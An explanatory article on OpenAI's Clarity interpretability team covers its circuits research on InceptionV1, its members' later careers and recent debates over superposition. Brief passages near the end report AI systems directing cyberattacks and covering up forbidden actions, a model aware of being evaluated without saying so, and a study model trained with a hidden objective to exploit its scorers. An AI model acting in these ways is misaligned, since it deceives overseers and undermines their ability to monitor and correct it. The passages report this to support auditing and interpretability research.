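# Members of OpenAI's Clarity team and their later careers

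## What the Clarity team was and who belonged to it

The Clarity team, led by Chris Olah, was a small research group at the AI company OpenAI that tried to work out what the individual parts of a neural network compute. On his website, Olah describes his work as reverse engineering neural networks into algorithms that people can understand. The group published mostly in 2020 and 2021, in Distill, an online machine-learning journal that Olah had co-founded. The team no longer exists, but researchers still pursue its central idea. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) call the search for human-understandable circuits a central goal of mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a network's behavior through the computations of its internal parts.

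A neural network learns to recognize a dog through training, without anyone writing the rules. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one part influences the next, until its answers are right. The result is a huge collection of numbers that nobody can understand just by looking at them. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compared the problem to reverse engineering a compiled program, with the weights as the machine instructions.

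The Clarity team set out to study the neurons of one image classifier, InceptionV1, one by one. The network has about 10,000 of them. Most other interpretability researchers wanted a simple explanation of what a whole network does. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk for the computer vision conference CVPR, Olah (2020) split the job into two "not at all easy" steps, first understanding all the neurons correctly and then understanding the weights that connect them. The order matters because researchers can't interpret a weight if they don't understand the neurons it connects.

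### What the team looked for in InceptionV1

A neuron is a single unit of the network. It takes the outputs x₁, x₂, … of the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant b, and replaces a negative total with zero:

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Neuron 409 in layer 4b activates strongly for photographs of dogs' heads, but Olah pointed out in the talk that it could be detecting snouts or a kind of fur that only heads have.

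Feature visualization is one way to check. A program starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the neuron's activation. Everything in the finished image is there because it excites the neuron, so the image is evidence of causation, not just correlation. For neuron 409, the result combined a snout, eyes and fur in one structure, which suggests that the neuron responds to heads.

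A feature is what a neuron detects. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the first essay in the team's series of articles called the Circuits thread, defined a feature as a scalar function of the input, meaning a single number that depends on the picture. A feature may belong to one neuron or to a weighted combination of neurons in a layer, which the essay called a direction. People would guess some features in advance, such as curves, but others were a surprise, such as high-low frequency detectors, which respond where fine detail on one side meets a smooth area on the other. These detectors seem to help the network find the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background.

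A circuit is a set of features together with the weights between them. For two directions n₁ and n₂ in adjacent layers, with a weight matrix W between the layers, the strength of the connection is n₁Wn₂ᵀ. For two single neurons that is just one entry of the matrix. (In an image network each entry is itself a small grid of weights, one for each relative position.)

One of the circuits in *Zoom In* spans four layers and detects dogs' heads. It has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. Neurons at the end of the circuit take input from both pathways and respond to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that the network learned this method, since it could have used a much cruder one, such as detecting eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

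The team liked this kind of reading because it makes predictions. If a detector for right-facing heads does what it appears to do, deleting it should make the network worse at recognizing right-facing animals. Olah reported in the talk that the network did misclassify animals facing right after the detector was deleted. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) went further and set a network's weights by hand to reproduce an algorithm they had identified in InceptionV1.

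Many neurons don't have a single meaning, though. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualization shows whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately, so the neuron isn't responding to a subtle resemblance between them. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic and considered them a major obstacle. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

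Their explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. In their interpretation, InceptionV1 spreads its car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs. This is possible because an n-dimensional space has room for only n perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. The overlap does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture.

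By the time of the talk, Olah counted about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 neurons as understood "quite well", with about 80% coverage in the early layers. He told the audience that no one yet understood any non-trivial neural network, and posed fully understanding one as a challenge.

### The three claims of *Zoom In*

Olah and colleagues condensed their view into three claims:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and researchers can study and understand them rigorously.
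2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study just as rigorously.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different models and for different tasks. The authors called this universality.

They modeled the list on three claims that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of those claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. The authors chose this comparison because they thought a strong claim was worth stating even if it might turn out to be false.

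The three claims are unevenly supported. For the first two, the researchers had worked examples that other people could check. They described their evidence for universality as only anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in several image networks of different designs, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet, the standard collection of labeled images. But these are simple features from early layers, where agreement between networks is least surprising.

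If universality holds in a strong form, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of visual features and use it across models. If it mostly fails, they would have to study each of a few important models from scratch and hope that models stop changing every year. Olah remained enthusiastic after leaving OpenAI. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he said that some low-level visual features seem to mirror results from neuroscience.

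Some researchers disputed even the first claim, arguing that image networks rely mainly on texture and that neurons which look meaningful often aren't. A commenter on a forum post announcing *Zoom In* worried that researchers might become very good at telling stories about 95% of a network's weights while missing something important in the other 5%. Another replied that one could rebuild the network from the understood 95% and measure how much performance it lost. The team understood less than a third of InceptionV1's neurons, so it could not try this on the full network. In 2021, Voss and colleagues conceded that they usually looked at the largest weights and did not know how much the many small ones mattered.

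### Who belonged to the team

OpenAI does not seem to have published a roster of the team. The closest thing is the end of Olah's June 2020 CVPR talk, where he credited Ludwig Schubert, Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov under the heading "Clarity Team". Including Olah, that list gives five members.

*Zoom In*, published that March, lists six authors, all affiliated with OpenAI, and these six were the core of the team. The sixth was Shan Carter. The author contributions statement names Olah as the main writer, drawing on the research and thinking of "the entire Clarity team", and credits Carter, Petrov, Schubert and Cammarata with building the tools that made the research possible. By the June talk, Olah was listing Carter among "our friends at other orgs", so Carter had presumably left OpenAI in the spring.

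For everyone else, the evidence is mostly bylines, and a byline doesn't establish that someone belonged to an OpenAI team, because the Circuits thread was an open project. By the time of the talk, its online discussion channel had more than 300 members, and about ten researchers from several institutions were working on circuits.

Two of the group's publications studied networks other than InceptionV1. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied an agent that plays a video game, and *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh and colleagues, 2021) studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. The table lists the Distill articles up to March 2021. Most of the dates from December 2020 onward come from the *Publications* list on Chelsea Voss's website. The author order for several articles comes from ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning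 papers.

| Date | Article | Authors, in order |
|---|---|---|
| March 10, 2020 | *Zoom In* | Olah, Cammarata, Schubert, Goh, Petrov, Carter |
| April 2020 | *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* | Olah, Cammarata, Schubert, Goh, Petrov, Carter |
| June 2020 | *Curve Detectors* | Cammarata, Goh, Carter, Schubert, Petrov, Olah |
| Second half of 2020 | *Understanding RL Vision* | Hilton, Cammarata, Carter, Goh, Olah |
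| December 8, 2020 | *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* | Olah first; Voss among the co-authors |
| January 27, 2021 | *High-Low Frequency Detectors* | Schubert, Voss, Cammarata, Goh, Olah |
| January 30, 2021 | *Curve Circuits* | Cammarata, Goh, Carter, Voss, Schubert, Olah |
| February 4, 2021 | *Visualizing Weights* | Voss, Cammarata, Goh, Petrov, Schubert, Egan, Lim, Olah |
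| March 4, 2021 | *Multimodal Neurons* | Goh, Cammarata, Voss, Carter, Petrov, Schubert, Radford, Olah |

Chelsea Voss is the clearest later addition. *Zoom In* only thanks Voss, for conversation and references about systems biology. In September 2020 Voss was publishing other work at OpenAI, on training models to summarize text from human feedback. Between December 2020 and April 2021, Voss co-wrote seven Distill articles with the group, two of them as first author. That is enough to count Voss as a member in practice, even without a roster.

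On the available evidence, Jacob Hilton is better described as a close collaborator than as a member. He was the primary contributor to *Understanding RL Vision*, and his four co-authors had all co-written *Zoom In*. But he appears only in the acknowledgments of *Zoom In*, and in the June talk Olah mentioned Hilton's forthcoming paper without naming him as part of the team. His short biography from MATS, an AI safety research program, lists his work at OpenAI as reinforcement learning from human feedback, scaling laws and interpretability, and doesn't mention a team.

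The other three people in the table each collaborated on a single article. Alec Radford developed CLIP and advised Goh weekly on the project about it. Ben Egan and Swee Kiat Lim wrote one of the two code notebooks that accompany *Visualizing Weights*, a version for the programming library PyTorch.

### The end of the team

By March 2021 the group had split up. *Multimodal Neurons* lists Goh, Cammarata, Voss, Petrov and Radford under OpenAI; Carter under Observable, a company that makes data visualization tools; and Schubert and Olah with no affiliation.

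None of the members seems to have published an account of when or why the team ended, but the likely period is fairly short. Olah was still signing as "OpenAI Clarity Team" in June 2020, and he and the other staff who went on to found the AI company Anthropic split from OpenAI around the end of that year. Most interpretability research at OpenAI stopped after the split. Several of Olah's former colleagues stayed at the company, but by 2022 most of them had moved to other work. The obvious explanation is that the team had lost its leader, but this is unconfirmed.

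Finished work kept coming out for a few more weeks. *Branch Specialization*, with Voss as first author, appeared on April 5, 2021. *Weight Banding*, by Petrov, Voss and colleagues, followed three days later and described the horizontal stripes in the final-layer weights of many image classifiers. The paper acknowledged that circuits research had so far worked on a very small scale, and expressed hope that larger patterns such as the stripes would help the field reach a higher-level account of neural networks.

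Dan Mossing now leads another interpretability team at OpenAI, according to MATS's *Dan Mossing*. He co-wrote the 2025 paper on weight-sparse transformers with five others, none of whom co-wrote the Clarity team's articles. The Clarity team had already raised the idea of sparse networks. Voss and colleagues saw some hope in them because they would eliminate the troublesome small weights. In the 2025 paper, Gao and colleagues trained language models with most of their weights held at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections, and then pruned each model down to the part that a given task needs. The remaining parts often included neurons that correspond to natural concepts, with a few interpretable connections between them.

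## Chris Olah, Shan Carter and Ludwig Schubert: research and later work

Olah, Carter and Schubert had worked together for years before the Clarity team published anything. All three came to OpenAI from Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group. The March 2021 byline no longer lists any of them at OpenAI. Olah and Carter later worked together again at Anthropic, while Schubert's later career is harder to trace.

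### Olah before Anthropic

In 2015, while at Google, Olah wrote the blog post that introduced DeepDream with Alexander Mordvintsev and Mike Tyka. DeepDream exaggerates whatever a network detects in a photograph, so that dogs' faces, for example, appear in clouds. The Clarity team acknowledged in *Zoom In* that all its work on InceptionV1 was indebted to Mordvintsev. In 2016 Olah, Dario Amodei and four others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which lists practical research problems in preventing accidents with machine-learning systems.

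Olah and Carter launched Distill in 2017 as a journal for articles that explain machine learning with interactive diagrams. The Circuits thread was also an experiment in format for the journal. Distill invited short, early-stage articles on single circuits or small families of features, and its editors thought the format might be great or terrible. The journal went on hiatus in July 2021, a few months after the team's last articles.

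In 2018, Olah first tried to explain neurons by their weights, and built several tools to do so. Goh then extended the work, and Cammarata applied it to much larger and deeper circuits, with Olah advising throughout. Olah presented the ideas in 2019, the year before *Zoom In*, in a keynote at VISxAI, a workshop on visualization and AI.

The essay proposes how the field should judge its results. Olah and colleagues thought interpretability resembled what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn described as a field without a paradigm, where researchers don't agree on what to study or what counts as success. Some of their peers wanted a benchmark, and others wanted to test whether explanations help users. The team preferred to follow natural science and test claims about circuits by their predictions, as in the experiment with the deleted dog-head detector. Each such claim covers only a tiny part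 of the network, but they hoped researchers could eventually break down claims about a whole model into claims about circuits.

### From image neurons to language models

Olah and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and he built its interpretability team. The team studied transformers, the networks behind language models. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage and colleagues hoped that reverse engineering these networks would help explain current safety problems and perhaps anticipate those of future models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the blogger testingthewaters treats this hope as the field's original motivation.

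A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Elhage and colleagues studied simplified transformers with at most two layers of attention heads. In the two-layer models they found induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern. Suppose "Mrs. Dursley" appears once in a text and "Mrs." comes up again later. A head in the first layer has already added to "Dursley" the information that "Mrs." came before it. A head in the second layer uses that information to locate "Dursley" and make it more likely as the next word. This takes at least two layers because the second head depends on the first head's output.

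The next project took up superposition, which the Clarity team had proposed on thin evidence. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough to check the idea directly. It compresses a list of features x into fewer numbers and then tries to recover the list:

x′ = max(0, WᵀWx + b)

How the network stored five features in two dimensions depended on how often the features occurred. When all five were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five in a pentagon. So superposition can happen, and rare features encourage it. The experiment doesn't show whether large networks also use superposition, and Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, now disputes the team's original evidence that InceptionV1 does.

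If features overlap, researchers need a way to separate them. Anthropic's team used sparse autoencoders, second networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of many features, few of them active at once. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gives the recipe. For an activation vector x, the autoencoder computes

f(x) = max(0, Wₑx + bₑ) and x̂ = W_d f(x) + b_d

and training minimizes

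‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖W_d,ᵢ‖

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes active features, and λ sets the balance between them. In one run on a one-layer model, with 131,072 features and λ at 2, about 100 features were active at a time and the reconstruction preserved 98% of the model's performance, measured by prediction loss. Raising λ to 10 shortened the explanation to about 20 active features, but the preserved performance fell to 91%.

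In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. A human rater scored how well each neuron or feature matched a clear explanation, on a scale up to 14. The median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for features. By May 2024 the team had extracted up to 34 million features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

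A feature that makes sense to people may still play no part in the model's computation. Jack Lindsey tested this on a four-layer model by setting individual features to zero or doubling them, and measuring how much worse the predictions became. The effect was significantly larger than chance would explain, though Lindsey called the results preliminary. In the same collection of updates, a colleague, Tom Henighan, compared superposition to caloric, the imaginary fluid that scientists once used to explain heat. Henighan warned that experiments might well disprove superposition one day, but added that a wrong theory can still lead to useful results.

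In March 2025 the team moved from listing features to following how they interact. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the index of the team's publications, describes *Circuit Tracing* as a way to trace the "step-by-step" computation behind a response to a single prompt. The method replaces parts of the model with a more interpretable substitute built from sparse features, then calculates how much each active feature contributes to later features and the answer. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then produced "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento". *Zoom In* had called for this kind of test by intervention. But the researchers got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

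### Olah's case for safety and the team's new priorities

Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), which Hubinger wrote after much discussion with Olah, is the fullest early account of why Olah thinks this work matters for safety. One use is auditing, in which researchers systematically inspect a model before release and may catch a dangerous flaw that ordinary tests missed. Another is to change how people build AI, so that they understand what they are making instead of only checking whether it performs well. Olah also considered using a powerful model as a microscope, so that people could learn from the knowledge inside it without letting it act.

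One objection is that interpretability could fail on the most powerful models, where it matters most. Olah guessed that networks would become easier to understand as they approached human ability, because their concepts would become clearer, and harder again once their concepts went beyond human ones. This remains a guess, and the early layers of InceptionV1 provide little evidence for or against it.

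Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Companies currently find ways around a model's safeguards by trial and error, he argued, but examining the model's internals might let them block such attacks systematically. His goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

Bilanz's *Die sieben Anthropic-Gründer, die kurz davor stehen, Multimilliardäre zu werden* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, names Olah among Anthropic's seven co-founders, and The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026) describes all seven as leading the company. Fortune (October 2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*, reported that one share, held through the founders' joint company, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except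 the election of most of the board. Olah therefore shares control of Anthropic with the other founders.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3 that the interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but over the past year had turned to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behavior. It also does basic research on how models think and generalize.

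Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Developers now rely heavily on reading a model's written reasoning, and this could stop working if models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such incidents want to know what the model was "thinking", and they may not be able to learn this from its outputs alone. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment.

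In May, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) published one product of the newer approach, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. If the reconstruction is good, the description must have carried much of the information. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful explanation, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods. These descriptions are useful to an auditor, but they don't show how the weights produced the activation, which was the Clarity team's original question.

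(Dan Mossing is among the authors of that paper, which lists Anthropic as its only affiliation. The MATS biography that places Mossing at OpenAI is therefore probably out of date.)

Google DeepMind's team made this turn before Anthropic. On December 1, 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to solving safety problems directly. Earlier that year, the team had found that sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods at detecting harmful intent in prompts. Disappointment with the tools thus played a larger part at DeepMind than in the reasons Lindsey gives. Lindsey's update describes the team's position and is not evidence that Olah has given up on the goal of understanding networks completely.

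### Shan Carter: the activation atlas and a return to interpretability

Carter came to machine learning from the graphics department of The New York Times. In 2016 he and Daniel Smilkov made TensorFlow Playground, a web page where visitors can watch a small neural network learn. His best-known contribution to interpretability is the activation atlas, which he published in Distill in March 2019 with Zan Armstrong, Schubert, Ian Johnson and Olah. Carter was still at Google, while Schubert and Olah were already at OpenAI.

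The atlas deals with a limitation of looking at neurons one at a time. A network represents most things with many neurons at once, but there are far too many possible combinations to draw them all. Carter and his co-authors therefore drew only the combinations that occur when the network looks at real pictures:

1. They showed InceptionV1 a million images and recorded the activations of one layer at one random position in each. Each record is a list of several hundred numbers, one per neuron.
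2. A program arranged the million records on a flat map, keeping similar ones close together.
3. They laid a grid over the map and averaged the records in each cell.
4. For each average, they used feature visualization to make an image that produces a similar pattern of activations.

The result looks like a map of what the network can recognize, with animal heads in one region and buildings or food in others. It also exposes odd associations, such as a cell in the atlas for great white sharks that resembled the stitching of a baseball. The researchers confirmed this flaw by pasting a baseball into a photograph of a gray whale, which the network then classified as a great white shark. The map can mislead, though, because averaging may hide rare combinations and flattening hundreds of dimensions to two inevitably separates some things that belong together.

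Carter joined OpenAI between March 2019 and March 2020, when *Zoom In* listed him there. He worked on the team's tools, and the group presented much of its evidence in interactive diagrams. He left in 2020 but kept co-writing articles with his former colleagues. By March 2021 he was at Observable, whose co-founder Mike Bostock had also worked in graphics at the Times.

Carter was back in interpretability by October 2023, when *Towards Monosemanticity*, which he co-wrote, was published. His move from Observable therefore came between March 2021 and October 2023. In April 2024 he, Olah and three others wrote a recruitment post for Anthropic's interpretability team. The team then had 17 people, and Anthropic estimated that the field of mechanistic interpretability had perhaps 50 full-time positions.

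Carter's latest documented publications date from March 2025. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* cites Carter and Olah as authors of *Circuit Tracing*. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists Carter as an author of *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, which tested the kind of audit Olah had described in 2019. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the systems that score its answers, and asked four teams to discover what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model and had no access to its weights or training data, did not.

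### Ludwig Schubert: feature visualization and high-low frequency detectors

Schubert was at Google Brain when he, Olah and Mordvintsev published *Feature Visualization* in Distill in 2017. Researchers already knew the basic idea of changing an image until it excites a neuron, but the simplest version tends to produce noise that excites the neuron and doesn't look like anything recognizable. The article explained how to avoid this. One way is to shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at every step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. Another is to represent the image by its spatial frequencies instead of its pixels, which removes the advantage of very fine patterns.

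The article also showed why one image per neuron isn't enough. A program can produce several images for the same neuron and penalize similarity between them, which reveals different things the neuron responds to. One neuron in the article responds to cat faces and car fronts, and *Zoom In* later made it the standard example of a polysemantic neuron.

At OpenAI, Schubert worked on the team's infrastructure, including Microscope, a website for browsing neurons. His main research contribution was the analysis of high-low frequency detectors, a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. "Frequency" here means how quickly brightness changes across the picture, so grass or fur has high frequency and a blurred background has low frequency. Different neurons in the family respond to different orientations of the boundary between high- and low-frequency areas.

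Olah and colleagues admitted that these neurons had confused them at first. Schubert, Voss and colleagues explained them in the 2021 article by looking at the layer before. Some neurons there respond mostly to fine detail and others mostly to smooth areas. Call the total response of the first group H and of the second group L. A detector for fine detail on the left then computes roughly

max(0, H_left − H_right + L_right − L_left)

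This is a simplified version of a grid of many weights, but the method is the same. If the whole patch is grass, H is equal on both sides and cancels out, and if the whole patch is blurred, L cancels out. Only a boundary leaves a large positive total. Rotating the pattern of weights gives the other members of the family.

This is one of the team's more convincing results because the weights explain the behavior, the researchers could test it with artificial images, and it has an obvious use in finding the edges of objects. Some neuroscientists told the team that animals might have such detectors too. In *Bipartite Invariance in Mouse Primary Visual Cortex* (2023), Ding and colleagues described mouse neurons whose receptive fields divide in two, often along boundaries between areas of different spatial frequency. That fits the suggestion, though similar responses don't prove that mice and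 InceptionV1 use the same circuit.

The Clarity team's publications don't reveal where Schubert went next. His last documented position is at OpenAI.

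## Nick Cammarata: from curve detectors to a new reading of the team's evidence

Cammarata was first author of *Curve Detectors* and *Curve Circuits*, the Clarity team's most detailed study of one family of neurons. Unlike Olah, he stayed at OpenAI after the team broke up. He later joined Goodfire, a startup that builds tools for examining the insides of AI models. In October 2026 he published an essay there arguing that the team had misread some of its best-known evidence, including a circuit he had helped find.

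### Curve detectors

Curve detectors are neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines and edges, each at its own orientation. Cammarata and his co-authors tested this with feature visualization, which produced images full of curves, and with photographs. Nearly all the photographs that activated a detector most strongly contained a curve at the right orientation. When the researchers rotated one of these photographs, the detector gradually stopped responding and the one for the next orientation took over. Some weak activations came from images with only part of a curve or none at all. How much weak activations matter is still disputed, and the answer affects the numbers in Cammarata's 2026 essay.

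The weights show how the network builds such a detector. Take one that responds to an arch, the top part of a circle:

1. In the middle of the arch the curve runs horizontally, so at that position the detector has positive weights from earlier neurons that detect horizontal segments.
2. On the left the arch rises and on the right it falls, so the positive weights there come from neurons that detect rising and falling segments. At every position, the earlier neurons that excite the detector are the ones tangent to its curve.
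3. Earlier neurons with the opposing orientation have negative weights. A bowl, which is an arch upside down, activates those neurons and lowers the total.
4. Rotating the whole pattern of weights gives the detector for the next orientation.

The same idea works over several layers. The first layer detects simple edges, and later layers combine these into lines and slight curves, and then into full curve detectors. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues wrote the weights for such a network by hand, with no training, and its detectors responded much as the originals did. The algorithm they described is therefore enough to detect curves. Rebuilding the detectors is a much harder test than giving a plausible interpretation of a picture, though it doesn't prove that InceptionV1 does nothing else with these neurons.

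### Using a language model to explain neurons

Studying neurons this closely takes a person a long time, and language models have far more of them than InceptionV1. At OpenAI, Cammarata started a project to automate the work. Its results appeared in May 2023 as *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, by Bills, Cammarata, Mossing and colleagues. GPT-4 read passages of text along with the activations of one neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model, and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on passages of text. The closer the predictions were to the real activations, the higher the explanation scored.

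Most explanations scored badly. Cammarata now puts the share of interpretable neurons at about 1.7%, by the project's most generous measure. A low score can mean that a neuron has no simple meaning, or that GPT-4 failed to find it. At the time, the result fitted the common view that neurons were the wrong thing to study. Later that year, Anthropic's comparison of neurons with sparse-autoencoder features added support for that view.

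Cammarata was still at OpenAI for this project, and he was at Goodfire by October 2026. He moved at some point between those dates.

### The case against superposition

Cammarata calls his 26,000-word *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* an informal research essay and a working hypothesis. It challenges superposition, the team's explanation for polysemantic neurons. On that view, a network could have arranged its concepts across neurons in many almost equally good ways, so researchers learn almost nothing from two concepts sharing a neuron. They first have to separate the concepts, usually by training a sparse autoencoder, and then study the resulting approximation. If the view is wrong, they can go back to studying neurons and weights directly, as the Clarity team did.

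The car circuit in *Zoom In* was the team's main piece of evidence. InceptionV1 builds a car detector from detectors of parts such as wheels and windows. In the next layer, the car feature appears to spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Cammarata and Olah found this in 2019 and concluded that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it.

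This kind of storage requires a later neuron whose weights pick out the car's combination from everything else the dog neurons respond to. Cammarata now writes that no later neuron does this, and that the circuit was ordinary generalization and composition. It was the only example the team showed and the only one he ever saw. He knows of no published second circuit with the right shape.

He has a similar explanation for the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting on the essay, he thinks it detects a V shape that both share. In 2020 the team rejected the idea that the neuron was responding to a subtle resemblance between cats and cars, because feature visualization produced cat parts and car parts separately. But both kinds of image could contain the same V. If he is right, a V should excite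 the neuron even where there is no cat or car.

Losing these examples weakens the original argument but doesn't refute superposition. Anthropic's toy models had already shown that small networks can store features in superposition. Cammarata's more important evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1.

The original network's last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames faults in the architecture that made the later layers overflow, and weak tools that made them look even worse. Engineers have since found ways to help deep layers learn better. When he applied these improvements without changing the model's size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easily interpretable. If the same number of neurons is enough in a better design, a shortage of neurons can't explain why the original layer was so hard to interpret.

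He also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. This is a useful test of superposition, which predicts that smaller networks should mix more unrelated things together. Cammarata reports that their neurons became coarser instead. For example, a small network has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars. Whether a neuron covers a coarse concept or a mixture is partly a matter of judgment, but "cars" is easy to recognize as a coarse concept.

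### Recursive generalization

Many neurons still respond to things that look unrelated. Cammarata attributes most of these to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns to detect new things during training by branching out from what it already detects. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy". It then came to detect "diy", which contains those letters, and later "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the finished neuron might call the combination arbitrary, but each step was a small extension of the one before.

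Cammarata first described the idea in a subsection of *Multimodal Neurons* in 2021, before he had watched neurons grow during training. He has since retrained the original InceptionV1, tracked the least interpretable neurons he could find, and seen them expand to sensibly related features.

If he is right, the things that share a neuron are clues to what the network learned, which they wouldn't be under superposition. The practical gain may be smaller, because a chain of reasonable steps can link very different things, and an auditor who sees the neuron fire still has to find out which branch is responsible.

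### Neurons in large language models

The essay's widest claim is about modern language models. In these, a neuron computes

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the neuron's input, and g and u are lists of learned weights. The neuron then adds a·w to the residual stream, a running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. The vector w is fixed, but a can be positive or negative, so the neuron can add w or subtract it. Each sign is a "pole", and a neuron's two poles can have different functions.

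In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

These percentages depend heavily on how far into the weak activations a researcher looks. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, but it also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. An automated tool also assigned it unrelated functions, because the tool used only the preceding text and missed that the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. Cammarata warns against taking any single cleanliness score too seriously, but he included one because early readers felt lost without a rough number.

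Some researchers were thrilled with the essay, and one called it the most important AI paper of the year. Others were unimpressed. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch, *Media Monitor* reports, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly. Jacob Hilton, who had worked with Cammarata on *Understanding RL Vision*, objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Hilton's figure and the 90% estimate can both be right, because identifying what a neuron mainly does doesn't explain how millions of neurons produce an answer. Cammarata has acknowledged that some people took his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

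### Tests of the claim

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, came out on November 10. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its neurons into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. They kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%.

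This supports ignoring most weak activations, at least for the model's average performance. But it doesn't show that the remaining neurons mean anything, so Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions:

- A judge model used a description to tell whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
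- Activations simulated from the descriptions undid 73% of the restorable damage from removing a neuron. This test covered only strong activations.
- Agents used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy, since random text will seldom resemble whatever a specialized neuron detects. The other two are more impressive. They also help address the worry that a clever enough researcher can find something in common between any two things, because an invented connection would be unlikely to produce record-breaking activations. The researchers still found some neurons that are genuinely polysemantic. Cammarata is one of the paper's five authors, all at Goodfire, so the paper isn't an independent check.

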